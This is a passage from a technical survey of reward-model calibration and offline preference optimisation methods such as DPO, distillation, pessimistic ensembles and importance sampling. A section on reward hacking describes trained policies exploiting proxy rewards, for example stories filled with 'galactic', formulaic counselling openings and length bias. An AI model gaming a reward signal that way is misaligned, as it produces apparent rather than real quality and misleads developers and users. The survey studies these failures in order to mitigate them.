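*RewardUQ* reports calibration errors below 0.1 on RewardBench, a standard test, for reward models built on networks with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Reward models in general are probably less well calibrated than these, because the researchers chose training settings partly for good calibration. For many pairs of responses, the smaller models put the probability of either response being preferred near 50%, and they were slightly overconfident on the rest.

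Other recent papers test different kinds of probability estimates. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests models that predict whether a response is bad, normal or good. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) test a model from their own company, FuturixAI, that estimates the probability that a mathematical answer is correct. They measure its error on 25,600 responses that a policy generated during training, and compare this with the error of a judge that is built on the same 27-billion-parameter network and reads the probability from the next token.

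| Model | Probability predicted | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models in *RewardUQ* | Winning a comparison | Below 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Quality tier | 0.267 |
| Ordinal reward model | Quality tier | 0.106 |
| Ordinal reward model, extra fine-tuning | Quality tier | 0.052 |
| Next-token judge | Correct answer | 0.141 |
| FuturixAI's decision model | Correct answer | 0.074 |

Only the first row tests the probabilities that soft labels need. In the three quality-tier rows, accuracy rises from 70% to 81% to 91% as calibration improves.

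*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) compared the calibration of many Bradley–Terry reward models with their rank on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to rank higher, but the correlation was imperfect. It was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, where a small mistake can make a whole answer wrong.

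The formula in their appendix turns scores into probabilities by dividing each score by the sum of all four. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it should use the exponentials of the scores. Without the exponentials, adding a constant to all four scores changes the probabilities, and a negative score can produce a negative probability. If the experiments followed the printed formula, they did not measure the calibration of the models' win probabilities.

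Thies and colleagues also prove that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on larger sets of responses. A model can predict every pairwise win rate correctly and still give the wrong probability that a response is the best of three. Soft labels over three or more responses therefore need a separate calibration test.

An average over all pairs can also hide errors on particular kinds of response. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) rewrote responses to add features such as jargon, vagueness or list-like structure, then compared how often people and four reward models preferred the rewritten version. The smallest difference between the models' preference rates and people's was about 15%, for structure. A policy can exploit such errors during training.

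### What comparisons can identify

Comparisons determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a tutorial on fast decision models, points out, a single Bradley–Terry score therefore has no probabilistic meaning on its own.

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not affect pairwise losses. The constant also cancels in the exact solution for a single response, because adding 3 to every score raises $\beta\log Z(x)$ by 3. DRO can account for the shift if its value network learns the new value for that prompt.

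A naive pointwise method that uses the same value of $\beta\log Z$ for every prompt cannot correct for a constant added to all of a prompt's reward scores. With $\beta = 0.1$, adding 3 to the scores raises every target log-ratio for that prompt by 30 nats. In the earlier example with five equally likely responses, B's target would change from −13.7 to +16.3. Training would then push the model to make B about 12 million times as likely, although B starts at 20% and its probability should fall almost to zero.

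Developers can choose a zero point by convention, but this doesn't make scores comparable. *RewardUQ* describes a training penalty on the squared sum of a pair's two scores, which pulls their average towards zero. The penalty is useful when combining scores from several reward models, since each model's scores could otherwise be offset by a different constant, which would look like disagreement. But it pulls a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones towards the same average.

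Comparisons may also leave the scale of the underlying reward undetermined. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a Bradley–Terry model in which the noise in people's choices depends on the prompt:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right).$$

Here $q(x)$ is the noise scale. A reward gap of 3 with $q=2$ gives the same 82% win rate as a gap of 1.5 with $q=1$, so preference labels determine only the ratio of the gap to $q$. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model avoids this ambiguity by assuming that $q$ is 1 for every prompt.

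Even perfectly calibrated win probabilities do not determine which target to use. A calibrated Bradley–Terry model would produce a gap of 1.5 for both prompts, which gives the correct soft label. But if the goal is to maximise the underlying reward, the right targets at a beta of 0.1 are 30 nats for the first prompt and 15 for the second.

### Models trained on absolute ratings

A reward model can instead learn from ratings of single responses, typically by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and a human rating from 1 to 5. Ratings for different prompts share a zero point, so a 4 for one prompt can be compared with a 2 for another, at least if raters use the scale consistently.

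*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses a bound on the pairwise error to argue that accurate scores also imply accurate gaps between scores. If the typical (root-mean-square) error of a single score is 0.3, the error in the gap between two scores is at most 0.6 on average. The reverse does not hold, because a model trained on comparisons can get every gap right while all its scores for a prompt are too high by 100.

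The drawback is that a one-point rating gap might correspond to a 60% win rate on one task and a 90% win rate on another. A developer therefore can't treat the gap as a log-odds, and still has to fit a curve that converts rating gaps into probabilities.

In theory, comparisons need not be much less informative than scores. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies a learner that sees either a numerical score for each completed sequence of decisions or only which of two sequences someone preferred. The error bound has the same leading form in both cases, falling with the inverse square root of the number of examples, apart from constants that depend on the preference model. This fits the argument above, because the optimal policy for a given starting point depends only on differences in reward. The result does not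 make scores for different prompts comparable, and it assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Errors of scale

An overconfident reward model may rank responses correctly but exaggerate every gap. If it doubles every score, the squared distillation loss for a pair becomes

$$(2g-\beta u_\theta)^2 = 4\Big(g-\frac{\beta}{2}u_\theta\Big)^2.$$

Apart from the factor of 4, this is the loss for the original scores with beta halved. In the running example, doubling the scores raises the gap from 1.5 to 3.0, the target from 15 to 30 nats, and the soft label from 0.818 to 0.953. Halving beta instead would give the soft-label loss the same minimum, but training would take a different path because labels closer to 1 produce different gradients.

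A uniform scale error is easy to correct because a developer who tries several values of beta and keeps the best will compensate for it, even without knowing it exists.

This no longer works when the error differs between prompts. Suppose two prompts each have a pair of responses with a true reward gap of 1.5, but the reward model doubles the scores for the second prompt. The table shows the distillation targets in nats. At a beta of 0.1, the correct target for both pairs is 15.

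| Prompt | Reported gap | Target at beta = 0.1 | Target at beta = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scale | 1.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Doubled scale | 3.0 | 30 | 15 |

Changing beta moves both targets but keeps the second twice as large as the first. If the reward model multiplies the scores for prompt $x$ by $s(x)$, the policy learns the optimal solution for a beta of $\beta/s(x)$ on that prompt. The policy therefore moves too far from the reference policy on prompts with exaggerated scores ($s(x) > 1$) and not far enough on prompts with compressed ones ($s(x) < 1$).

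A standard calibration test can completely miss errors that cancel out across groups of prompts. Suppose a reward model assigns a gap of 1.5 to pairs from two equally large groups, which implies an 82% chance that the first response wins. The true gap is 0.75 in one group, where the first response wins 68% of the time, and 3 in the other, where it wins 95% of the time. The overall win rate is still 82%, so the calibration error for these pairs is almost zero. Yet distillation sets a target of 15 nats for both groups, when the targets should be 7.5 and 30.

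Few studies measure calibration prompt by prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) comes close. It scored 100 reference-policy responses to each of 10 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and found that the relationship between a response's score and its rank among the 100 varied considerably across prompts. But *InfAlign* calls a score "calibrated" when it matches the response's rank, as it does after the quantile transformation. The variation is not direct evidence of scale errors, because some of it could arise from responses to some prompts really differing more in quality than responses to others.

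### Which changes each method ignores

The methods differ in which changes to the scores affect them. In the table, "yes" means that the training targets stay the same, and "after retuning" means that adjusting one global setting, such as beta or a multiplier on the scores, can restore them. The last column covers any transformation that keeps the order of responses within each prompt, even if the transformation differs between prompts.

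| Method | Constant added per prompt | All scores multiplied by one number | Scores multiplied by a different number per prompt | Any increasing change within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label from the higher score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantile reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gap divided by the prompt's standard deviation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard label with a minimum gap | Yes | After retuning | No | No |
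| Squared distillation | Yes | After retuning | No | No |
| Soft label | Yes | After retuning | No | No |
| Margin set by the score gap | Yes | After retuning | No | No |
| Pointwise target with a value for each prompt | Yes, if the value adapts | After retuning | No | No |
| Thumbs-up above a fixed cutoff | No | After retuning | No | No |

Scale errors don't affect training on hard labels, but they do affect filtering pairs by score gap (fourth row), because an exaggerated scale lets near-ties through the filter on some prompts.

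The methods at the top of the table are immune because they ignore the information that might be wrong.

### Fitting the scale to held-out labels

The simplest repair is to divide every gap by a single number $T$, called the temperature:

$$p=\sigma(g/T).$$

The developer chooses the $T$ that makes a held-out set of preference labels most probable. If the reward model's scores are all twice as large as they should be, the best $T$ is 2. Dividing by $T$ does not change ranking accuracy. For squared distillation, dividing score gaps by $T$ has the same effect on the minimum as multiplying beta by $T$, but fitting $T$ takes much less compute than training a policy for each value of beta.

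Platt scaling is a slightly more flexible version with two fitted numbers, $p=\sigma(ag+b)$. For soft labels on pairs, $b$ has to be zero, because swapping the two responses must turn a probability of $p$ into $1-p$. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary conversations between users and chatbots, applies Platt scaling to score gaps on a reward-model benchmark. Afterwards, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on average.

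A calibration fitted to one set of responses may not hold for others. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted Platt scaling to 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then kept it fixed while the policy trained. They calibrated the next-token judge the same way, but its calibration error during training was almost twice that of the decision model. When they trained only on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the decision model's average predicted probability of a correct answer was 28%, but only 17% of answers were correct. This error depends on the prompt, so no single temperature could correct it for both easy and hard problems. More labels would not necessarily help, since about 100 were enough in their tests on fixed data.

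Calibration also depends on the kind of label. If 82 of 100 people prefer A, a dataset that stores the majority vote contains only "A beats B", and fitting a temperature to many such labels pushes the prediction towards 100%. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) studies this problem in image classification and language inference, using datasets with many human judgements per item. Predictions fitted to a single hard label per item matched the spread of human judgements less well than predictions fitted to the spread itself. A more flexible fitting method did not remove the gap. The study did not test reward models, but the same mismatch would affect a temperature fitted to majority votes.

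Mixing in human labels, as DP3O does, limits the damage from badly scaled reward scores. If the reward model predicts 95% instead of 82% for many pairs like A and B, giving it and the human labels equal weight produces an average label of about 89%. This lowers the target lead from 3.0 to 2.0, closer to the correct lead of 1.5. The DP3O experiments do not isolate this benefit, because soft labels alone also beat DPO there.

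### A learned scale for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues try to learn the scale of each prompt. They use margins based on how strongly human annotators preferred the winner, not on a reward model's scores, and test two ways to combine a margin $m$ with a prompt scale $q(x)$:

$$-\log\sigma\!\Big(\frac{\Delta}{q(x)}-m\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\log\sigma\!\Big(\frac{\Delta-m}{q(x)}\Big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the winner's lead in implicit reward. With a margin of 1.5 and a scale of 2, the first loss requires a lead of 3 before the expression in brackets becomes positive, while the second requires only 1.5. In the second version, the scale changes how sharply the loss reacts around the margin but leaves the margin itself alone. Both are margin losses, so neither gives the lead a finite target.

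Learning $q(x)$ is difficult because most prompts in the data have only one pair. Khorasani and colleagues prove that a single pair cannot determine the scale in the second version, even if the margin and the value inside the logistic function are known. Several pairs can, but only if their margins are inconsistent with each other. Margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over E and 2 for A over E do not determine the scale, because one set of response rewards could produce all three. If the third margin were 1 instead of 2, no set of response rewards could produce them, and the inconsistency would determine $q$.

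The practical method therefore pools information across prompts:

1. Split the prompts into five groups and train five trial policies, each on four of the groups.
2. Measure each pair's lead under the trial policy that did not train on its prompt.
3. Train a small network to predict a scale from the prompt, between ½ and 2. It learns larger scales where leads tend to fall short of their margins and smaller ones where they exceed them.
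4. Freeze the network and train the final policy.

The best version used the second loss and divided each response's log-ratio by the response's length. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first two columns give win rates against DPO on HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, with a Skywork reward model as the judge. The last column gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

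| Method | 400 prompts | 800 prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.4% |
| Margins with a constant scale | 62.0% | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| Margins with a learned scale | 68.0% | 65.3% | 21.6% |

The learned scale clearly helped in this comparison, and it beat the constant scale 57.7% of the time when the judge compared them directly. The benefit was small without length normalisation, when the learned scale won 55.8% of comparisons with DPO on the 800 prompts and a constant scale won 54.8%. All the results come from one random seed, and the five trial policies add considerably to the compute needed for training.

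It is also unclear what the network learned. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the fitted scale may reflect mistakes by the trial policies as well as noise in human judgements. They prove that, without length normalisation, differences in how much response lengths vary can alone produce different scales.

There is no evidence yet that the method can correct a reward model's scale errors. If a reward model doubled the margins for one prompt, a scale of ½ would cancel the error in the first loss. In the second loss, which gave the best results, the required lead would still be twice as large as it should be, whatever the scale.

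### Disagreement between annotators

Even a calibrated score gap can have two meanings. Suppose response A beats response B in 60% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 0.4. Everyone may find the responses about equally good and lean slightly towards A, or 60% of people may strongly prefer A while 40% strongly prefer B. The soft label is 0.6 in both cases, but in the second case a policy that moves towards A will disappoint a large group of users.

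Annotators often disagree strongly about which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Annotators favoured different responses, with at least one preference more than slight, in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most of the disagreements came from differences in taste or unclear prompts, not from mistakes. For example, people disagreed about how long or technical an answer should be, or whether the model should have refused.

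The researchers then trained reward models with eight billion parameters and compared their score gaps on different kinds of pair. For a model trained on average ratings from HelpSteer2, the average gaps were:

| Annotators' judgements | Average score gap |
|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Strong preferences in both directions | 1.34 |
| All diverging preferences | 1.22 |
| Mostly judged a tie | 0.86 |

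Pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed had score gaps nearly as large as pairs on which they agreed. Bradley–Terry models had the same problem. Training them on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made their predictions less extreme, but this also happened for agreed pairs, where predictions fell from 79% to 67% on MultiPref. The training therefore did not separate disputed pairs from agreed ones.

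Language models used as judges may be worse calibrated. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) compared frontier models with a panel of people on 24 pairs of charts. The models' agreement was about four times as far from the panel's as a calibrated predictor's would be, and they often gave firm verdicts where people were divided. Soft labels from such a judge would be almost the same as hard labels, though the sample is small and covers only charts.

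A dataset with one label per pair cannot show whether an unexpected label on a close pair is a mistake, a minority opinion or chance. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) calculates how well one judgement can reveal whether a label has been reversed. If reversed and correct labels are equally likely and the true gap is $d$, the best possible test is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. That is 18% for a gap of 1.5 and 48%, close to guessing, for a gap of 0.1. Identifying every reversed label among 100,000 pairs would require gaps of around 11.5 or more.

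With several judgements per pair, a reward model can also learn how much people disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response, where the mean represents its overall quality and the variance represents how much people differ about it. These models were better at telling divisive pairs from those people agreed on, improving the AUROC by 0.16. The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one, and guessing gives 0.5. The losses for soft labels and distillation don't include the variance, so a developer would have to decide separately whether to drop divisive pairs, give them less weight or train the policy to ask what the user wants.

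## Reward hacking when the data are fixed

Reward hacking is a rise in a proxy score without a matching rise in quality. It is easiest to see in online training, where the policy can keep generating new responses until it finds ones the reward model overrates. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model online, once to write short stories and once to reply to counselling patients. The reward model's scores kept rising in both runs, but scores on separate benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories and from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", and about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay".

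Their remedy depends on new responses from the policy. Every five steps, another language model reads a sample of the latest ones and writes penalties for habits the reward model seems to encourage. With these penalties, the final scores were 60.5 and 3.80.

Offline training produces no new responses to inspect. The policy also cannot search for responses that the proxy reward overrates, so Sun and colleagues consider offline training less vulnerable to reward hacking than fully online training. Errors in the proxy reward can still reach the policy through the data.

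### How proxy errors reach the policy

A response in the dataset can have the wrong score. Suppose B in the running example should score 0.5, but the reward model gives it 1.5 because it is long. The score gap between A and B shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5, and with beta at 0.1 the distillation target shrinks from 15 nats to 5. A hard label doesn't change, because A still has the higher score. If the reward model gives B 2.5 instead, the label becomes "B beats A", and DPO trains on it as strongly as on a correct label.

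A scoring error shared by many responses is a larger risk than a single wrong score, which does little harm. If the reward model overrates long responses throughout the dataset, the policy can learn to write long responses, even to prompts outside the dataset.

A reward model can also mislead training even if it is accurate on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that optimisation can concentrate on responses whose reward the model greatly overestimates. In offline pipelines, some of this selection happens before training starts, when they sample several responses and keep the one with the highest score.

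Suppose the true quality of the responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The table shows what happens, on average, to the highest-scoring response.

| Responses sampled | Score above average | True quality above average | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
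| 200 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 1.94 |

The lowest-scoring response is underrated for the same reason, so the score gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses is twice the true gap. The label on such a pair is usually still correct, but a distillation target based on the gap would be twice as large as it should be. Sampling more responses still improves the winner's true quality in this example. If very large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, the top of a large sample may consist mostly of overrated responses, and the winner's true quality can level off or fall.

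The policy can also go wrong when every score is correct, because a pairwise loss allows both responses to lose probability to a third that nobody scored. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why beta doesn't prevent this. Near the start of training, when the log-ratio difference $u_\theta$ is small, the DPO loss is approximately

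$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,u_\theta + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,u_\theta^2.$$

The middle term favours the winner, and the squared term limits how far the policy moves. If the current policy generated both responses, the average gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of the KL penalty. In offline training, this is true only while the policy is close to the reference policy that generated the data. As training moves it further away, the squared term still limits how much the policy changes on responses in the dataset, but no longer on other text.

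DPO on human labels has this problem to the same degree, because the problem doesn't depend on where the labels come from. Human labels avoid the reward model's errors, but people also make mistakes and have biases, including a preference for longer answers, and the policy can learn these instead. Selection adds little error when annotators compare two randomly sampled responses, but it adds more when they pick the best and worst from a large pool.

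### Over-optimisation without a reward model

A policy is over-optimised when moving further from the reference policy makes it worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this pattern in 2022 for policies optimised against a learned reward model. The gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then fell.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues reported in 2024 that offline methods over-optimise even without an explicit reward model. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that stops training on a pair once the winner has a fixed lead. According to Nguyen and colleagues, quality fell under all three methods once the divergence passed a certain point. The pattern appeared across model sizes and was often clearer in smaller models. A penalty on response length did not prevent it.

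The proxy in these experiments is the implicit reward, which can fit the training labels better and better while the policy's responses get worse.

The cause is less certain. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues blamed poor coverage, since a fixed dataset leaves most possible responses unlabelled. Tang and colleagues, also in 2024, found that offline methods degraded more than online ones, but that data coverage and quality could not convincingly explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues blamed the weakened KL restraint. These explanations are hard to separate because training on fresh responses both improves coverage and restores the restraint.

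In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they trained several models with DPO on UltraFeedback. The win rate against the starting model rose during the first few passes over the data and then dropped sharply. Stopping when the validation loss was lowest did not select the best version of the model, so a developer who relies on early stopping needs to test the model's responses.

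Over-optimisation doesn't appear in every experiment. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO training in rounds, with a single reward model and improved responses in each round. Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness stayed largely stable, which the paper presents as evidence against reward hacking. But these tests could miss many kinds of hacking, because a policy that pads its answers or flatters the user may still solve mathematics problems as well as before.

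### How much optimisation the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much more in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold reward model was Nemotron-70B, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and used the gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs.

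The study covers two ways of optimising against the proxy without training a policy. Best-of-N selection picks the response with the highest proxy score from up to 8,192 samples. Exponential tilting reweights the same samples by the exponential of their proxy scores, as in the formula for the optimal policy. The researchers then measured the gold reward of the selected or reweighted responses.

The highest gold reward each proxy could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of $M$, the number of comparisons. As $M$ rises from 600 to 300,000, that square root grows by a factor of only 1.4. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when labels were exact, and about 95% to 96% when the researchers drew noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The experiment therefore shows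 that the returns from more comparisons diminish steeply, but gives weaker support to the exact formula.

The formula comes from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. If $K$ is the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gain in gold reward is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

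where $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a prompt. A divergence of $K$ is roughly enough to pick the best of $e^K$ responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is about $s\sqrt{2K}$. The data impose a separate limit, because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses. If each response is relevant to 1% of prompts, 300,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 8.7 nats, and doubling the data adds only 0.7.

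This limit applies to any method of learning from the comparisons, including DPO, but only in the simplified model, where a comparison between two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models and policies generalise from the responses they were trained on.

The experiments also cover a narrow range of divergence. Best-of-8,192 has a conventional divergence of about 8 nats, and no reweighting of 8,192 samples can exceed about 9. Trained policies often move much further. In Song and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the divergence was 49 nats even with an explicit KL penalty. Exponential tilting assumes a policy that fits the scores perfectly and never moves probability outside the sample. The results therefore measure the harm from errors in the reward model, but not the harm from an imperfect fit or from drift to unscored text.

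### Training on preferences biased by length

Fisch and colleagues tested trained policies in an experiment with a known bias, where the task was to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They trained an oracle reward model on the original human preferences, used it to relabel every pair, and treated its scores as the gold reward. When the two summaries differed in length by at least 10%, the oracle scored the longer one higher 61% of the time.

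They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won 20% to 80% of the time, in steps of 10 percentage points. Every label agreed with the oracle and only the selection of pairs was biased, so the experiment tests whether a method learns a false rule about length from correct labels.

For each training set, the researchers trained policies with DPO, IPO and several kinds of distillation. They trained the reward models for distillation on the same biased pairs, and all the models started from PaLM 2-XS. They tuned beta separately for each method and measured the average oracle reward of new summaries.

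When the longer summary won at most half the pairs, every method that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO by a statistically significant margin. This setting was harder because the oracle tends to favour longer summaries. Distillation from an ensemble of reward models was generally the best method there. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the pairs, distillation from a single reward model did best, and its advantage over DPO and IPO was also statistically significant.

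The advantage is larger than on Anthropic's unbiased helpfulness data, where single-model distillation tied with DPO and the ensemble won 49.7% of direct comparisons against DPO's 46.9%. The single reward model learned from the same biased pairs as DPO, so its advantage may come from better generalisation to new responses or from its finite scores, which limit how far the policy can follow the false rule. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

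### Pessimism over several reward models

The ensemble method is based on a principle called pessimism, which means choosing a policy that does well even if the least favourable plausible reward model is the correct one. For a set $S$ of reward models, Fisch and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r_i\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r_i(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,r_i(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

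Subtracting the reference policy's average score cancels any constant difference between reward models. If $S$ is small, it may not contain a good reward model, but if it is very large, at least one member gives almost any change a low score, so the policy stays close to the reference policy.

Let $\pi_i$ be the optimal policy for reward model $r_i$. Substituting the formula for $\pi_i$ into the objective shows that the highest value it can reach under $r_i$ alone is

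$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_i).$$

This is the forward KL divergence, which takes the reference policy as its first argument and averages over that policy's responses. Fisch and colleagues conclude that the pessimistic solution is the $\pi_i$ for which this divergence is smallest.

The proof swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, which in general requires $S$ to include every weighted average of its reward models, so the result can fail for a short list of models. Suppose A and B are the only responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. One reward model scores A higher by 1.5, and another scores B higher by 1.5. Any change from the reference policy loses reward under one of the models, so the pessimistic choice is to keep the reference policy. The forward-KL rule would instead select one of the two optimal policies, moving 15 nats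 toward either A or B arbitrarily. Adding the average of the two models to $S$, which scores A and B equally, restores the correct answer.

In practice, training minimises a softer version of the rule:

$$\min_{r_i\in S}\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r_i,\pi_\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta).$$

For each small batch of data, the policy distils whichever reward model it already matches best, while the second term, weighted by $\gamma$, keeps it close to the reference policy. Even with one reward model, this term has a pessimistic effect because it allows for other reward models with similar score gaps.

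Developers can estimate the forward KL term offline, using responses that the reference policy wrote before training. Up to a constant, it is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over those responses, so it works like additional imitation training. It strongly penalises a policy that makes the reference policy's usual responses very unlikely, but only weakly penalises smaller shifts of probability to unusual responses. If a tenth of the probability moves to a response that the reference policy almost never writes, the forward KL divergence can be as low as 0.1 nats.

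Fisch and colleagues also added this term to ordinary DPO. The term gives the implicit reward gap a finite target, but the resulting policies did no better than distilled policies on the biased summaries. The benefit there seems to have come mainly from distillation.

### What the ensemble knew

The researchers used their knowledge of the bias to build the ensemble. From each training set, they drew five subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time, and trained a reward model on each. The five models therefore differed in how much they favoured longer summaries.

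When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy often best matched a reward model with the opposite bias. Fisch and colleagues suggest that this explains the ensemble's success, since distilling from such a model offsets the bias in the data. An ensemble of versions of a single reward model, taken from different stages of its training, required no knowledge of the bias but brought no improvement.

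This limits how far the result applies to real datasets, where developers may not know which shortcut the labels encourage. Developers who do know could instead train one reward model on a balanced subset. The main comparison doesn't include that simpler option, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from pessimism and how much from rebalancing the data.

### Length bias in labels and scores from one source

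Matrenok and colleagues compared methods that all used the same reward model, ArmoRM. QRPO and REBEL trained on its scores, while DPO and SimPO trained on labels derived from those scores. The researchers measured whether each trained policy's responses with higher implicit reward were also longer, relative to reference responses to the same prompt.

The relationship was clearly positive for DPO and about as strong for SimPO, even though SimPO's loss adjusts for length, which made its responses shorter on average. It was much weaker for QRPO and REBEL.

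ArmoRM's developers explicitly trained it to counteract length bias, so the result doesn't show that scores are less biased than labels in general. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that turning the scores into labels may have undone the correction. For example, if the longer response wins 60 pairs by 0.2 and loses 40 pairs by 0.3, the average score gap is zero, but the labels still favour the longer response 60 to 40. If a reward model overrates long responses, training on its scores could instead pass on the full size of its error.

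The measurement also has a possible confounder. An implicit reward sums the changes in log-probability, relative to the reference policy, over all the tokens in a response. These changes are positive on average for text the policy writes, so longer responses can have higher implicit rewards even if training changed only the wording. Some of the difference between methods could therefore reflect how far each policy moved from its reference policy.

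For the Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, QRPO's AlpacaEval win rate was 65.6% before length correction and 49.8% after. The other three methods had higher win rates after the correction. A drop after correction usually indicates long answers, so answers can be long even when implicit reward is only weakly related to length.

### Importance sampling

Nguyen and colleagues try to restore the KL restraint without generating new text. They use importance sampling, which reweights data from one distribution so that its averages match those of another. Their method multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by

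$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

If both responses have become a tenth as likely as they were at the start, the pair's weight is 0.01, so it has almost no further effect. Ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 1, so it keeps training on text that the policy has largely stopped generating.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the online DPO loss, provided the reference policy generated the data and both policies can produce the same responses. The weights also make the squared term's gradient match the KL gradient again. In practice a few weights could become very large, so the method caps them, which introduces some bias but improves stability. The printed formula appears to contain a mistake, because it takes the larger of the weight and the limit, which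 would set a minimum instead of a maximum.

The proof doesn't help with responses missing from a real dataset. If probability drifts to an unseen response, the weights on the existing pairs shrink and training slows down, but nothing pulls the policy back, so Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping.

The importance-sampling method was tested on TL;DR summaries with Llama-3.2-3B, using labels from a gold reward model. With beta at 0.01, DPO and most of the other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the training data and then declined. The importance-sampling method kept improving or levelled off, at a divergence of about 30 nats. χPO also largely avoided the decline. It adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster than the KL penalty when a response becomes far more likely than before.

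The gains were smaller with beta at 0.05 and a single pass over the data.

| Method | Anthropic HH win rate, judged by GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| DPO with importance sampling | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

The last two columns come from training on UltraFeedback. Other models wrote its responses, so the proof's assumption about the source of the data doesn't hold there.

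### Guarantees without knowing who wrote the data

Importance sampling and χPO both require the probability of each response under the policy that generated it. Developers often can't calculate this probability, for example when the responses come from a proprietary model. Barla and colleagues developed PEPO, which doesn't need it.

PEPO splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a small add-on to the policy on each part with a variant of DPO. When the model answers a prompt, PEPO gives each response the lowest probability that any member of this ensemble assigns to it, apart from a correction for each prompt, and rescales the results. A response therefore becomes likely only if all the members support it. If three members give a response probabilities of 30%, 0.1% and 0.1%, PEPO uses 0.1%, before the correction and rescaling.

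The guarantee depends on how well the data cover a good policy $\pi^*$. For a single prompt, the measure is

$$C^*=\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)},$$

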